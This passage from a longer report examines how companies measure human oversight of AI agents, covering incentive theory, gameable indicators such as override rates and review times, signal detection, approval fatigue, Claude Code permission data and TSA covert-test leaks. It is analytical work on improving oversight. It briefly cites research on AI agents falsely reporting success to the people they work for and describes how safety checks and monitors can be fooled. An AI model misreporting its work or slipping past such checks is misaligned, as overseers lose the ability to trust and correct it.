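On a fixed wage, the operator works up to that limit and is willing to divide the time as the company asks, since neither task pays more than the other. Suppose the company then adds a bonus for the recorded task. That task is no more tiring than understanding the invoice but now pays more, so the operator spends every minute on it. Any bonus above zero has this effect. If the work is worthless without some understanding of the invoices, the company is now paying more for work that has no value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove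 that the best linear contract in this situation is a fixed wage, even if the operator doesn't mind risk.

They use the result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. A builder with a bonus for speed would skimp on attention to detail, which the homeowner can't easily specify or check.

The result is so stark because the two kinds of attention are perfect substitutes. In a more general version of the model, where they may help or hinder each other, the best reward for the measured task, for a worker who doesn't mind risk, is

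α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the company of a little more attention to the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much more costly attention to one task makes further attention to the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly attention to the unmeasured task becomes more costly as the worker gives it more. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward shrinks, possibly to zero. When they help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be larger than B₁. Waiting out a minute with the newspaper doesn't help an operator check a payment, but having the supplier file open makes it easier to compare account numbers. If the software counts how often the operator opens that file, a reward for opening it could improve the checking.

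The fixed-wage result may not carry over to AI oversight, because it depends on the operator doing a useful amount of checking without a reward. That is plausible for a teacher or a builder with some pride in the work, but less certain for someone who answers 600 prompts a week in the state that Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. If unrewarded attention has already fallen close to zero, the company has less to lose by trying a bonus.

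Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose dividing the work. They find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and give stronger incentives to the person doing the measured tasks. A finance department could pay one employee by results to match amounts to orders, and pay another a flat salary to investigate suspicious suppliers. Neither employee would then have a reason to neglect unmeasured work in favor of measured work.

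### The angle between the score and the work

A company that still wants to reward a composite score needs some idea of how much of the reward will be wasted. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described performance measures by their risk, which comes from noise in the measure, and their distortion, which is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what creates value. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, derives a geometric form of distortion for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

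Suppose an operator puts effort e₁ into lengthening reviews, e₂ into adding overrides and e₃ into finding errors. The value of this effort to the company is f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + f₃e₃, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the values of one unit of each kind. Its effect on the score is g·e, where g lists the points that one unit of each kind adds. The burden of the effort on the operator is ½(e₁² + e₂² + e₃²), so each further unit of any one kind is more tiring than the last. The operator earns a salary plus a bonus of b for each point of the score.

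The operator raises each kind of effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. This gives e₁ = bg₁, e₂ = bg₂ and e₃ = bg₃, or e = bg for short. A larger bonus makes the operator work harder, but the proportions stay the same, because they depend only on g. The value of the effort minus its cost is then b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g), and the bonus that makes this as large as possible is

b* = (f·g) / (g·g) = (|f| / |g|) cos θ

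where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two lists when drawn as arrows, and θ is the angle between the arrows. With this bonus the gain is ½|f|²cos²θ. A measure that pointed in exactly the same direction as the value would give ½|f|², so the share of the possible gain that the company can reach is cos²θ.

Suppose only the effort to find errors has any value, so f = (0, 0, 1), and the score responds to the three kinds of effort by g = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Then f·g is 0.4, the length of g is √0.34, or about 0.58, and the cosine is about 0.69. Its square is 0.47, so even the best possible bonus achieves less than half of the available gain. The operator puts 60 per cent of their effort into longer reviews and extra overrides. Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, notes that accounting researchers call such effort window dressing. In his model workers cannot owe money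 to the employer, so the employer has to leave them part of the gain. On his formula, the company's own profit in this example would be only about 24 per cent of what it could earn if it could specify the effort directly.

These figures assume that a unit of effort raises each indicator equally before weighting, and they get much worse if padding is easier than that. If the same effort adds three times as much to review time or overrides as it does to the catch rate, g becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.4), the cosine falls to 0.30, and the catch rate's share of the gain falls to about 9 per cent. The company's weights are the same in both cases, so a designer who looks only at the weights will miss most of the distortion.

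The same geometry explains why a strong correlation in old data is a poor reason to choose an indicator. Gibbons, drawing on Baker's work, argues that a measure is valuable if it induces valuable actions. If complicated invoices take longer to read and contain more errors, review time and errors caught will rise and fall together from week to week. That correlation comes from the invoices, so a bonus for review time will reward reviewers for waiting, even if they catch no more errors.

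Gibbons also points out that the cost formula in this version of the model doesn't let the three kinds of effort compete for attention. A bonus on the composite therefore always produces some extra effort to find errors, however wastefully, and oversight improves. Oversight gets worse only if padding takes attention away from the invoices, as in the model of Holmstrom and Milgrom.

### A score that rises from 48 to 74

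In an invented example, a company converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100. A one-minute review and a five per cent override rate each score 100, and the catch-rate score is the percentage of planted errors that the operator flags. The operator starts with reviews of 24 seconds, an override rate of two per cent and a catch rate of 60 per cent. After learning the scoring rule, the operator leaves prompts open until the average review takes 54 seconds, and rejects enough harmless payments to raise the override rate to 4.5 per cent. Doing this distracts the operator, and the catch rate falls to 50 per cent.

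| Indicator | Weight | Before | After | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | 0.3 | 40 | 90 | 12 | 27 |
| Override rate | 0.3 | 40 | 90 | 12 | 27 |
| Planted errors caught | 0.4 | 60 | 50 | 24 | 20 |
| Composite score | 1.0 | | | 48 | 74 |

The score has gone up by more than half, but both parts of real oversight have got worse. If the planted errors resemble real ones, the operator used to miss 40 real errors in every hundred and now misses 50, so a quarter more get through. At 600 payments a week, the operator also rejects 15 more than before, which holds up suppliers for no reason.

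In a weighted sum, a gain on one indicator can offset a loss on any other. Here, a ten-point drop in the catch rate lowers the score by four points, and waiting eight more seconds per prompt raises it by four. An operator who kept the padding and caught no planted errors would score 54, still above the original 48.

*Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization* (2024) treats this as a general problem with summary scores, where the people or institutions being scored optimise the summary but do worse on the underlying metrics. Critics have faulted the US Medicare agency's hospital ratings, one of the paper's examples, for a similar mismatch. The paper looks for designs in which raising the score also improves every underlying metric. A weighted sum cannot meet that standard if its parts can move separately. Even a score that met it would be no better as evidence of oversight than the metrics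 themselves.

A company might respond by giving the catch rate more weight. With a weight of 0.6 on the catch rate and 0.2 on each of the other two measures, the operator's score still rises, from 52 to 66. If the other two weights are kept equal, the change in behaviour lowers the score only when the catch rate has more than five-sixths of the total weight. At that point the composite is almost entirely the catch rate, so its usefulness depends on how well planted errors represent real ones. *Misaligned Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper about managers who divide resources between tasks, finds that the best contracts put more weight on the dimensions an employer can measure well, and that stronger incentives on a poorly measured dimension make gaming worse. If operators can tell planted invoices from real ones, a heavier weight on the catch rate rewards them for searching for the planted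 ones.

Changing the formula is another option. A weighted geometric mean multiplies the indicators after raising each to the power of its weight:

G = x₁^0.3 × x₂^0.3 × x₃^0.4

Designers like the geometric mean because a very low value on one indicator pulls down the whole score, and a zero makes the score zero. In the example, however, it rises from about 47 to about 71. The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, and review time and overrides have more than doubled while the catch rate has fallen by only a sixth. With the same padding, the operator's catch rate could drop to about 18 before the score returned to its starting value. The formula therefore penalises neglect only when it is nearly total, which is too late for a company that wants to stop bad payments.

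### Floors and what they invite

A floor, or gate, is a minimum that one indicator must reach regardless of the others. If the floor on the catch rate is 55, the operator passes before the change, at 60, and fails after it, at 50, because waiting longer can't make up for a catch rate below the floor.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes gates of this kind for deciding whether an organisation may use an AI system. Assessors would rate each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability, where control includes how reliably people can override or shut down the system. In high-risk settings, every rating must reach its threshold, so a high rating in one area can't offset a low rating in another. Weighted averages are optional, and only for low-risk administrative uses. The proposal is untested and rates deployments rather than individual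 operators, but the same reasoning applies to operators, whose good marks for record-keeping shouldn't make up for a failed override.

Floors also create problems, the first of which is chance. With only 20 planted errors a month and a floor of 55 per cent, an operator whose true catch rate is 60 per cent will fall below the floor about one month in four, while one whose true rate is 50 per cent will clear it about two months in five. In safety-critical settings, Saparning would require the lower end of the confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, to clear the floor. This guards against lucky passes but takes many more planted errors. An operator who catches 12 out of 20 has a 95 per cent interval that reaches down to about 39 per cent. At that catch rate, it would take roughly 370 planted errors to lift the lower end above 55 per cent.

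A floor also gives people a point at which they can stop trying. Gibbons explains that when workers' pay depends on passing a hurdle, they lose the incentive to work once they pass it. An operator who has already caught enough planted errors for the month can make less effort in the last week. Someone who could reach 80 has no more reason to try than someone who could reach 56. People can also shift results between periods to pass a hurdle. Gibbons cites the food company H.J. Heinz, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by manipulating the timing of shipments and paying early for services.

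Operators just below the floor have a reason to gamble. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies workers who can make their results more variable without changing the average. To discourage this, an employer needs a reward in which each further improvement is worth no more to the worker than the one before. A floor breaks that rule because the point that clears it is worth more than all the points below. For example, an operator who catches half of the wrong amounts and half of the false account numbers scores 50 every month and fails. If this operator studied only the amounts, they might catch 90 per cent of the wrong amounts and 10 per cent of the false account numbers. Their score would still be 50 with an even mix of planted errors, but it would be 58 in a month when 60 per cent of the planted errors were wrong amounts.

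The crudest way to meet a minimum catch rate is to reject more payments. An operator who rejects 55 per cent of payments at random, without reading any, will catch about 55 per cent of the planted errors. A minimum catch rate therefore needs to be paired with a limit on false alarms, the share of sound payments that the operator rejects. Random rejection then fails because it raises both rates together.

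### When more indicators help

Measuring more things is a good answer to gaming under certain conditions, but a typical composite score doesn't meet them. Adding this second gate seems to support the common argument that a company should add measures, because an operator can fake one number but will find it hard to fake ten. Manheim and Garrabrant limit their formal models to a single measure and remark that several measures follow similar dynamics.

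New indicators help when they cover valuable work that the existing ones miss. Suppose wrong amounts and false account numbers matter equally, and the company plants only wrong amounts. The angle between the score and the value is 45 degrees, and its cosine is 0.71. Planting both kinds of error in equal numbers brings the angle to zero. Thiele cites a general result that an employer with enough suitable measures can remove the distortion entirely. An indicator that operators can pad is not suitable, because it widens the angle. If a company gives equal weight to n indicators that are equally easy to raise, and only one reflects useful work, the cosine is 1/√n and the share of the gain the company can reach is 1/n. Going from three indicators to ten would lower that share from a third to a tenth.

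Averaging can also cancel out errors if they are independent, which is why *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests combining measures. The average of four measures with independent errors of equal size has a typical error half as large as that of a single measure. The paper also suggests that choosing a measure at random each time might have a similar effect with fewer resources, though it leaves open how well this works when some measures are occasionally very wrong. But errors that were independent in last year's logs may no longer be independent once a score is announced to overseers. For example, a script that waits 50 seconds, clicks "show more information" and then approves the payment will raise both review time and requests for evidence, even though the errors in these two indicators may have been quite separate before anyone wrote it.

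The strongest case for more checks comes from *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper about AI agents that might falsely report success to the people they work for. If K separate checks detect a false claim with probabilities s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_K, the rate of gaming γ is at most the chance that all of them miss it:

γ ≤ (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_K)

An operator who approves something without reviewing it falsely implies that a review took place. A planted error, a later audit and a supplier's complaint might each serve as a check on such false claims. If each check detected half of them and the three were independent, only one in eight would get past all three. If all three relied on the same log, they would tend to miss the same claims, and the share that got through could stay close to half.

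The proof also assumes that the penalty for a detected false claim at least cancels the gain. It therefore limits how often gaming succeeds, but is less informative about how often people try. An operator who only loses the bonus when caught may still take the chance every day. Above all, the bound depends on rejecting any claim that fails even one check, which makes ten checks hard to get past. With a composite score, the operator in the example could fail the one indicator that mattered and make up the loss on the other two. Adding indicators to the average gives the operator more places to pick up points.

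## What overrides, approvals and review times can show

A company that gives up on a composite score still has to decide how far to trust each separate indicator. Four of them are easy to collect from the log of ordinary work: the override rate, the approval rate, the review time and the number of requests for evidence. None of these four shows whether a payment was wrong.

### Override rate

A company tracks the override rate to find out whether the operator is exercising independent judgement. A very low rate suggests someone too tired or inattentive to notice mistakes. But the rate depends on the AI agent as well as on the operator:

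R = pH + (1 − p)F

Here R is the override rate and p is the share of outputs that are wrong. H is the hit rate, the share of wrong outputs the operator flags, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs they flag. The formula assumes the operator rejects everything they flag.

The operator in the finance department rejected four payments out of 600, or 0.67 per cent. If the agent gets one payment in 500 wrong, there was probably only one bad payment that week, and four rejections are more than enough to have caught it. If it gets one in 50 wrong, there were about 12 bad payments, and the operator can't have stopped more than four of them. No override rate is right or wrong in itself, but the hit rate can't exceed the override rate, R, divided by the agent's true error rate, p. The estimate of p has to come from outside the log, for example from an auditor who checks a random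 sample of past payments.

Ghanem's comparison of the override rate with the machine's measured error rate can expose an operator who rejects too few payments. It can't show that an operator is doing well, because someone who rejects two per cent of payments when two per cent are wrong may be rejecting correct payments and approving wrong ones.

Hospitals have studied overrides for decades. A doctor overrides a warning by keeping a prescription that the hospital's software has flagged, for instance because two drugs interact. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of warnings. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of those overrides appropriate. In one study, doctors overrode 93 per cent of warnings about dosage, and 88.8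 per cent of these overrides were appropriate. In another, about doses for patients with kidney problems, doctors overrode 78.2 per cent of warnings, but 29.4 per cent of the overrides were appropriate. A hospital that treated frequent overrides as a sign of carelessness would have blamed the doctors in the first study, even though their overrides were more often appropriate.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in a group of primary care practices near Boston. Even among these clinicians, 68.2 per cent of the overrides were appropriate, although the rest exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure. This is good evidence that the override rate is a poor guide to the quality of the decisions. The figures don't show what rate would be healthy for AI oversight, where the operator overrides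 an action rather than a warning.

An operator can most easily raise an override rate by rejecting a few harmless payments. These rejections cause even less disruption if the agent resubmits each payment and the operator then approves it. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found a similar pattern in medical records, where many doctors who appeared to heed a warning later entered the same prescription again. The researchers counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override of the warning. The doctors may have had sound clinical reasons, but a log of their first responses would have been misleading. A company could similarly count only the rejections that still stand two days later.

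### Approval rate

If the operator can only approve or reject, the approval rate is 100 per cent minus the override rate. A company watches for very high approval rates, which may mean that people are approving prompts out of habit.

The best-known figures come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, which can ask users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 per cent of these prompts. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97 per cent, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users click through reflexively. That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't establish it, because a perfect reviewer would approve every safe, routine command, and Anthropic says most prompts are probably for such commands.

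The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections must reflect preferences about how to do the work rather than errors in the plan. A user who has studied the plan has some reason to spend less time on each command that carries it out, but this is safe only if the agent keeps to the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and they count this among the shortcuts that weaken oversight.

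Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is much better evidence than the approval rate. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) blocked the command. People may do better on real projects, because a destructive command in the test environment threatened nothing of the testers' own. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual review works badly, since it published the result while announcing that an automated check would replace most of the prompts.

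The easiest way to improve an approval rate is to change which actions require approval. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Suppose the finance operator sets up a similar rule for 500 routine payments. The operator's four rejections now come from 100 prompts instead of 600, so the approval rate falls from 99.3 to 96 per cent, although the same four payments were stopped. The rule might be sensible, since it leaves more attention for the other 100. But a company comparing approval rates over time has to compare them for the same kinds of action.

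### Review time

Review time is meant to show whether the operator read the material before deciding. A review can be short for innocent reasons. The payment may be one of 50 identical ones, the operator may know the supplier well, or the prompt may have arrived at a bad moment. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. A long review might mean that the invoice was complicated, or that a phone call interrupted the operator.

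*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about review time in AI oversight. The researchers watched 36 people work with a coding agent on six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect, meaning an error that the automatic checks missed, in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

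Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This seems to support review time as an indicator, but the times cover the whole task, so some of the extra minutes probably went into repairing the code after participants found the defect. The difference might be smaller for operators who review payments, because they have nothing to repair after rejecting one.

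The successful participants also spent more of their time not typing, 62 per cent compared with 43 per cent. They may have been reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. A company that treated idle time as a sign of neglect could penalise its best reviewers. If it rewarded idle time, it would also reward an operator who leaves a prompt open and reads the news, which is the easiest way to lengthen a review. More sensors might not help. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked the participants' eye movements with smart glasses and their heart rate and breathing with a watch, but neither device reliably showed whether someone had caught a defect.

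### Requests for evidence

A careful operator asks for more information when a decision is doubtful, and the company can count these requests. But operators may ask rarely because the prompt already shows the invoice, the order and the supplier's account number, or often because the software makes the information they need hard to find. One clinician in the hospital interviews complained of needing six clicks to get one answer.

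The coding study shows that the number of checks may reveal little about the quality of oversight. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory automatic one, yet they fixed fewer than half of the defects. In 23 tasks they did only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 tasks they tested a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these the result could reveal the defect. Participants did not recognise the defect in five of those 35 tasks and did not fix it in another four. They fixed it in the remaining 26, and fixed two more defects by other routes.

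One task asked for a program that kept a running total of a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example might miss this error, as might a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the error at once, because the total should have been zero. A log would record each of these three tests as one check.

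Participants made extra checks in 91.7 per cent of silent-defect tasks in the first half of the session and 91.4 per cent in the second, but the share of defects they fixed rose from 27.8 to 51.4 per cent. They seem to have targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. An organisation that only counted checks would have missed this improvement.

An operator can raise the count of information requests by clicking "show more information" on every payment, or by asking the agent whether it is sure. To exclude such requests, the company would need someone to judge whether each one was relevant to the risk, which takes time and leaves room for disagreement. When a second researcher independently classified a sample of participants' messages to the agent, the two researchers agreed on 75 per cent of them.

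Asking operators how sure they are is unlikely to help. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed one. But these ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than others. Self-ratings are also the easiest indicator to inflate once something depends on them.

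### Catch rates and false alarms

None of these indicators measures errors caught, so a company may prefer to rely on the catch rate for planted errors. But that rate depends on both how well the operator can tell wrong outputs from sound ones and how readily the operator flags anything at all. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect signals among noise, separates the two.

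The theory assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the operator. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but there is some overlap, because some sound invoices look odd and some false ones look perfect. In the standard model, the suspiciousness of each group follows a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. The operator's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how suspicious an output must look before the operator flags it, measured from the midpoint between the two centres. A neutral criterion is zero, and a negative one means that the operator flags more readily. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are then

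H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table applies these formulas to three operators with the same sensitivity, d′ = 2, who each review 1,000 outputs of which 20 are wrong.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Sound outputs stopped | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (flags reluctantly) | 50% | 2% | 10 | 22 | 3.2% |
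| 0 (neutral) | 84% | 16% | 17 | 155 | 17.2% |
| −1 (flags readily) | 98% | 50% | 20 | 490 | 51.0% |

If the neutral operator flags more readily, moving to a criterion of −1, the catch rate rises from 84 to 98 per cent. The operator catches about three more errors but also stops about 335 more sound outputs, and is no better at telling the two apart. A company that looks only at the catch rate will record a large improvement, so it has to read that rate together with the false-alarm rate.

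Flagging more readily can be justified. In this example, operators make about 120 unnecessary stops for each extra error they catch, which might be worthwhile if a single missed error could bankrupt the company. Operators who flag more because the company has decided this and told them so are not gaming the metric, but an operator is gaming it if they do so only to raise a catch rate, knowing that it holds up hundreds of sound payments.

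The reluctant operator in the table catches half of the errors and has an override rate of 3.2 per cent, close to the rate at which Claude Code users reject permission prompts. Someone who rejected outputs at random at the same rate would probably catch one error or none. Even a company that knows the agent's true error rate can't use the override rate to tell these two people apart.

The two rates also give the sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z is the inverse of Φ. Anthropic's automated check is a real example, although its reviewer is a machine. Its first stage, a fast filter instructed to err towards blocking, caught 93.4 per cent of a set of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. A second stage takes a closer look at whatever the filter flags. With both stages, the check caught only 83 per cent of the dangerous actions but blocked just 0.4 per cent of ordinary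 ones. The second stage therefore lowered the catch rate but improved sensitivity, raising d′ from about 2.9 to about 3.6. These values are rough because the set had only 52 dangerous actions, but the rise in d′ shows that the catch rate alone can be misleading.

Anthropic doesn't report how often its 1,053 human testers rejected safe commands, so their sensitivity (d′) is unknown. It would be about 0.8 if they rejected three per cent of safe commands, a guess based on ordinary users' rejection rate, and zero if they rejected safe commands as often as dangerous ones.

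A company can estimate its operators' false-alarm rates with little work. Someone has to recheck the rejected payments and decide which were sound, but there are usually few of them. In the finance department, operators rejected four payments and approved 596. Reasonable people may still disagree about some cases, particularly when the question is how much risk to accept rather than whether an account number is correct.

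### Telling fatigue from gaming

Approval fatigue can lead an operator to approve a bad payment even when they aren't trying to improve their score. That operator may need fewer prompts or a break, rather than the different incentives that gaming calls for.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They didn't know what the researchers were measuring, so they were probably not gaming the metric. But without a false-alarm rate, it is unclear whether they had become worse at recognising danger or just less willing to reject commands in general.

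In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to more than a million reminders about vaccines, screening and other recommended care. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10 per cent less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients they saw, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This suggests that the quantity and redundancy of prompts matter more than how busy people are or how long a reminder has been in use. The study compared clinicians without changing the reminders they received, so it can't establish the cause. A clinician may also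 be right to ignore a repeated reminder if they have already dealt with the matter.

People sometimes turn off alerts when they get too many. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors, reports that staff sometimes deliberately disabled alarms because they were exhausted from earlier experience. The Claude Code users who switch off their permission prompts may have similar reasons. Both groups drop out of any record of how they respond, though neither is gaming a score.

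Inattention doesn't require tiredness either. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, participants fixed only one of 11. The second group had six people, so this is only a hint, but one task with correct code may have been enough to make them relax.

If fatigue grows with the number of prompts, a company can weaken oversight by requiring more reviews. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this effect. A guard program rates 125 actions by an AI agent and sends the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches a fixed number of reviews, its capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest policy sent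 64 per cent of the actions to the reviewer and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 per cent when the reviewer saw every action. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy sent 72 per cent and let 22 per cent of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39 per cent when the reviewer saw every action.

The simulation involved no people, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed decline in reliability. Real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh, and nobody has measured how quickly they get worse at this work. The percentages are therefore no guide to how many actions a company should send for review. The simulation does give a reason to be wary of another indicator, the number of actions a person has reviewed, because that number can rise as oversight gets worse.

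A company can look in its own logs for some differences between fatigue and gaming. Fatigue usually makes the indicators look worse, with shorter reviews and fewer rejections late in a shift, and it should ease after a break. Gaming makes the indicators look better and is likely to begin soon after operators learn the scoring rule. Review times that cluster just above the one-minute standard are a warning sign, as are rejections that the operator soon reverses.

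Fatigue and gaming can also occur together. A tired operator who waits out the minute on every prompt will have steady review times all day, so the log won't show the usual signs of fatigue. The operator's catch rate may still be falling, but the company will find out only if it plants errors or audits past decisions.

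## Cases in which the score and the real oversight came apart

Planting errors measures oversight better than review times or overrides do, but only if operators can't recognise the planted errors. The best evidence of what happens when they can comes from airport security and nuclear weapons sites, and content moderation is a related case. In each case, people had a score to protect, and the score didn't reliably show how well they did their work. None of them were approving an AI agent's actions, so the lessons apply only by analogy.

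### The same tests, run by two teams

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) carries out or supervises screening at about 440 US airports. It tests its screeners covertly by having someone pose as a passenger and try to get a gun or a simulated bomb past them. By law, a screener who fails a test must complete remedial training before doing that kind of screening again.

After a redesign in 2016, the TSA had two kinds of team test airport screeners. Local teams consist of TSA staff at the airport and testers they recruit nearby. Headquarters teams travel from airport to airport and repeat some of the local teams' scenarios. They get more training, and screeners are less likely to recognise them because they have no ties to the airports they visit. The TSA therefore treats a large gap between the two teams' results as a sign that something is wrong with the local results.

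The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the two sets of results in *Aviation Security* (2019). It used records of 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and about 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. At the checkpoint, screeners detected more threats in the local tests in all three half-years, whether the tester hid the item on the body or in a carry-on bag, and the gap exceeded the TSA's limit each time. For checked baggage, the gap stayed within the limit throughout. The government classifies the detection rates and keeps the limit secret, so the public can't tell how large the checkpoint gap was.

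The TSA already had reason to distrust its own tests, because screeners had done worse when an independent contractor repeated an earlier set. GAO (2016) told Congress that the agency's data had probably overstated screeners' performance. The TSA blamed this partly on airports' difficulty in keeping the tests secret. In new guidance, it told airports to vary the test times and not to recruit testers from the airport being tested. The gap that GAO found in 2019 existed despite this guidance.

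GAO's staff also watched some tests in person. Screeners passed all three local tests, which took place at one airport, but failed many of the 19 headquarters tests, which took place at three others. These numbers are too small to prove much, but the records show the same pattern. At one airport, the official in charge of the local tests stood at the checkpoint during them, and staff told GAO that this was routine. At another, a screener said colleagues often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag. Screeners could learn to recognise tests without being warned, as hospital staff learned to recognise hand-washing auditors.

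Leaks may not explain the whole gap. About 80 local teams built their own test bags, partly from items they bought themselves, and some of their simulated bombs may have been easier to find. GAO also included local results from small airports that the headquarters teams rarely visited. But the TSA's comparison leaves out most small airports, and its officials accepted that the results differed, so airport size is unlikely to be the main reason.

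The agreement on checked baggage may be further evidence that easy test bags weren't the main cause of the gap, though GAO doesn't explain the agreement. Local teams assembled the checked bags too, so easy bags would probably have produced a gap there as well. A familiar official or tester matters less when the screener never sees who handed in the bag. However, machines scan checked baggage and sound an alarm when something resembles an explosive, which could also make the results more uniform.

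The TSA reported the local detection rates every quarter to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and performance. Officials there were therefore judging the screeners by the higher set of figures. In October 2018, the TSA told the office it was reviewing the quality of the data and expected to have new measures by fiscal year 2020.

Even if the tests had stayed secret, they would have covered only part of the danger. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 ways to attack through the fast lanes for passengers it considers low-risk, but only one of the 30 test scenarios for fiscal year 2017 used such a lane. GAO (2019) has since closed its recommendation on choosing more realistic scenarios, after judging that the TSA had carried it out. As for the leaks, GAO testified in June 2019 that the department expected to finish reviewing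 the local tests by the end of July. Because the rates are secret, outsiders can't check whether the gap has closed.

### Tip-offs at San Francisco and Jackson

The leaks of covert tests at San Francisco International Airport were deliberate. A private company, Covenant Aviation Security, did the screening there under TSA supervision, as part of a pilot programme at five airports. On 6 February 2003, a security breach forced the evacuation of the largest terminal, affected more than 40 flights and cost an estimated $800,000. Later that month, journalists ran unauthorised tests at the checkpoints. The TSA's deputy director at the airport then had the camera control room warn checkpoint supervisors whenever covert testing began.

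The warnings soon went further, as the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, found in *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006). Between August 2003 and May 2004, control-room staff followed testers through the airport on camera and on foot, then radioed their descriptions and locations to the checkpoints. The staff sometimes also revealed how the testers had hidden the contraband, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US airport officials cheated on screening tests*. The inspector general's chronology lists four rounds of testing in that period.

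The TSA's managers said they wanted to respond quickly to breaches, and that Covenant's employees had broadcast the descriptions on their own initiative. Covenant's staff gave the inspector general evidence that the order came from a TSA manager. Both organisations had something to gain, since poor results could have counted against Covenant in a pilot programme, and the TSA's managers had just been through an expensive evacuation and unwelcome press attention. The inspector general doesn't settle how much either motive mattered.

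Employees, rather than the test results, exposed the scheme. In May 2004, a control-room employee refused to pass on the descriptions and urged Covenant's management to step in, and the company stopped the broadcasts. Until January 2005, however, supervisors were still told when tests had begun. By then, a screener had sent both organisations a list of allegations, which led to the official inquiries. TSA investigators thought the airport should have reported five security incidents, but the inspector general found that it had to report only one, and he found no evidence of an intentional cover-up.

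A well-known argument for frequent testing also comes from San Francisco. *New TSA Report* (Schneier, 2007) quotes a press account of a classified study in which the airport's screeners, who were tested several times a day, found about 80 per cent of fake bombs. According to the study, constant testing made screeners more suspicious and better at recognising bomb parts. That may well be right, but given the airport's history, it would help to know when those tests took place and whether anyone outside the airport confirmed the result.

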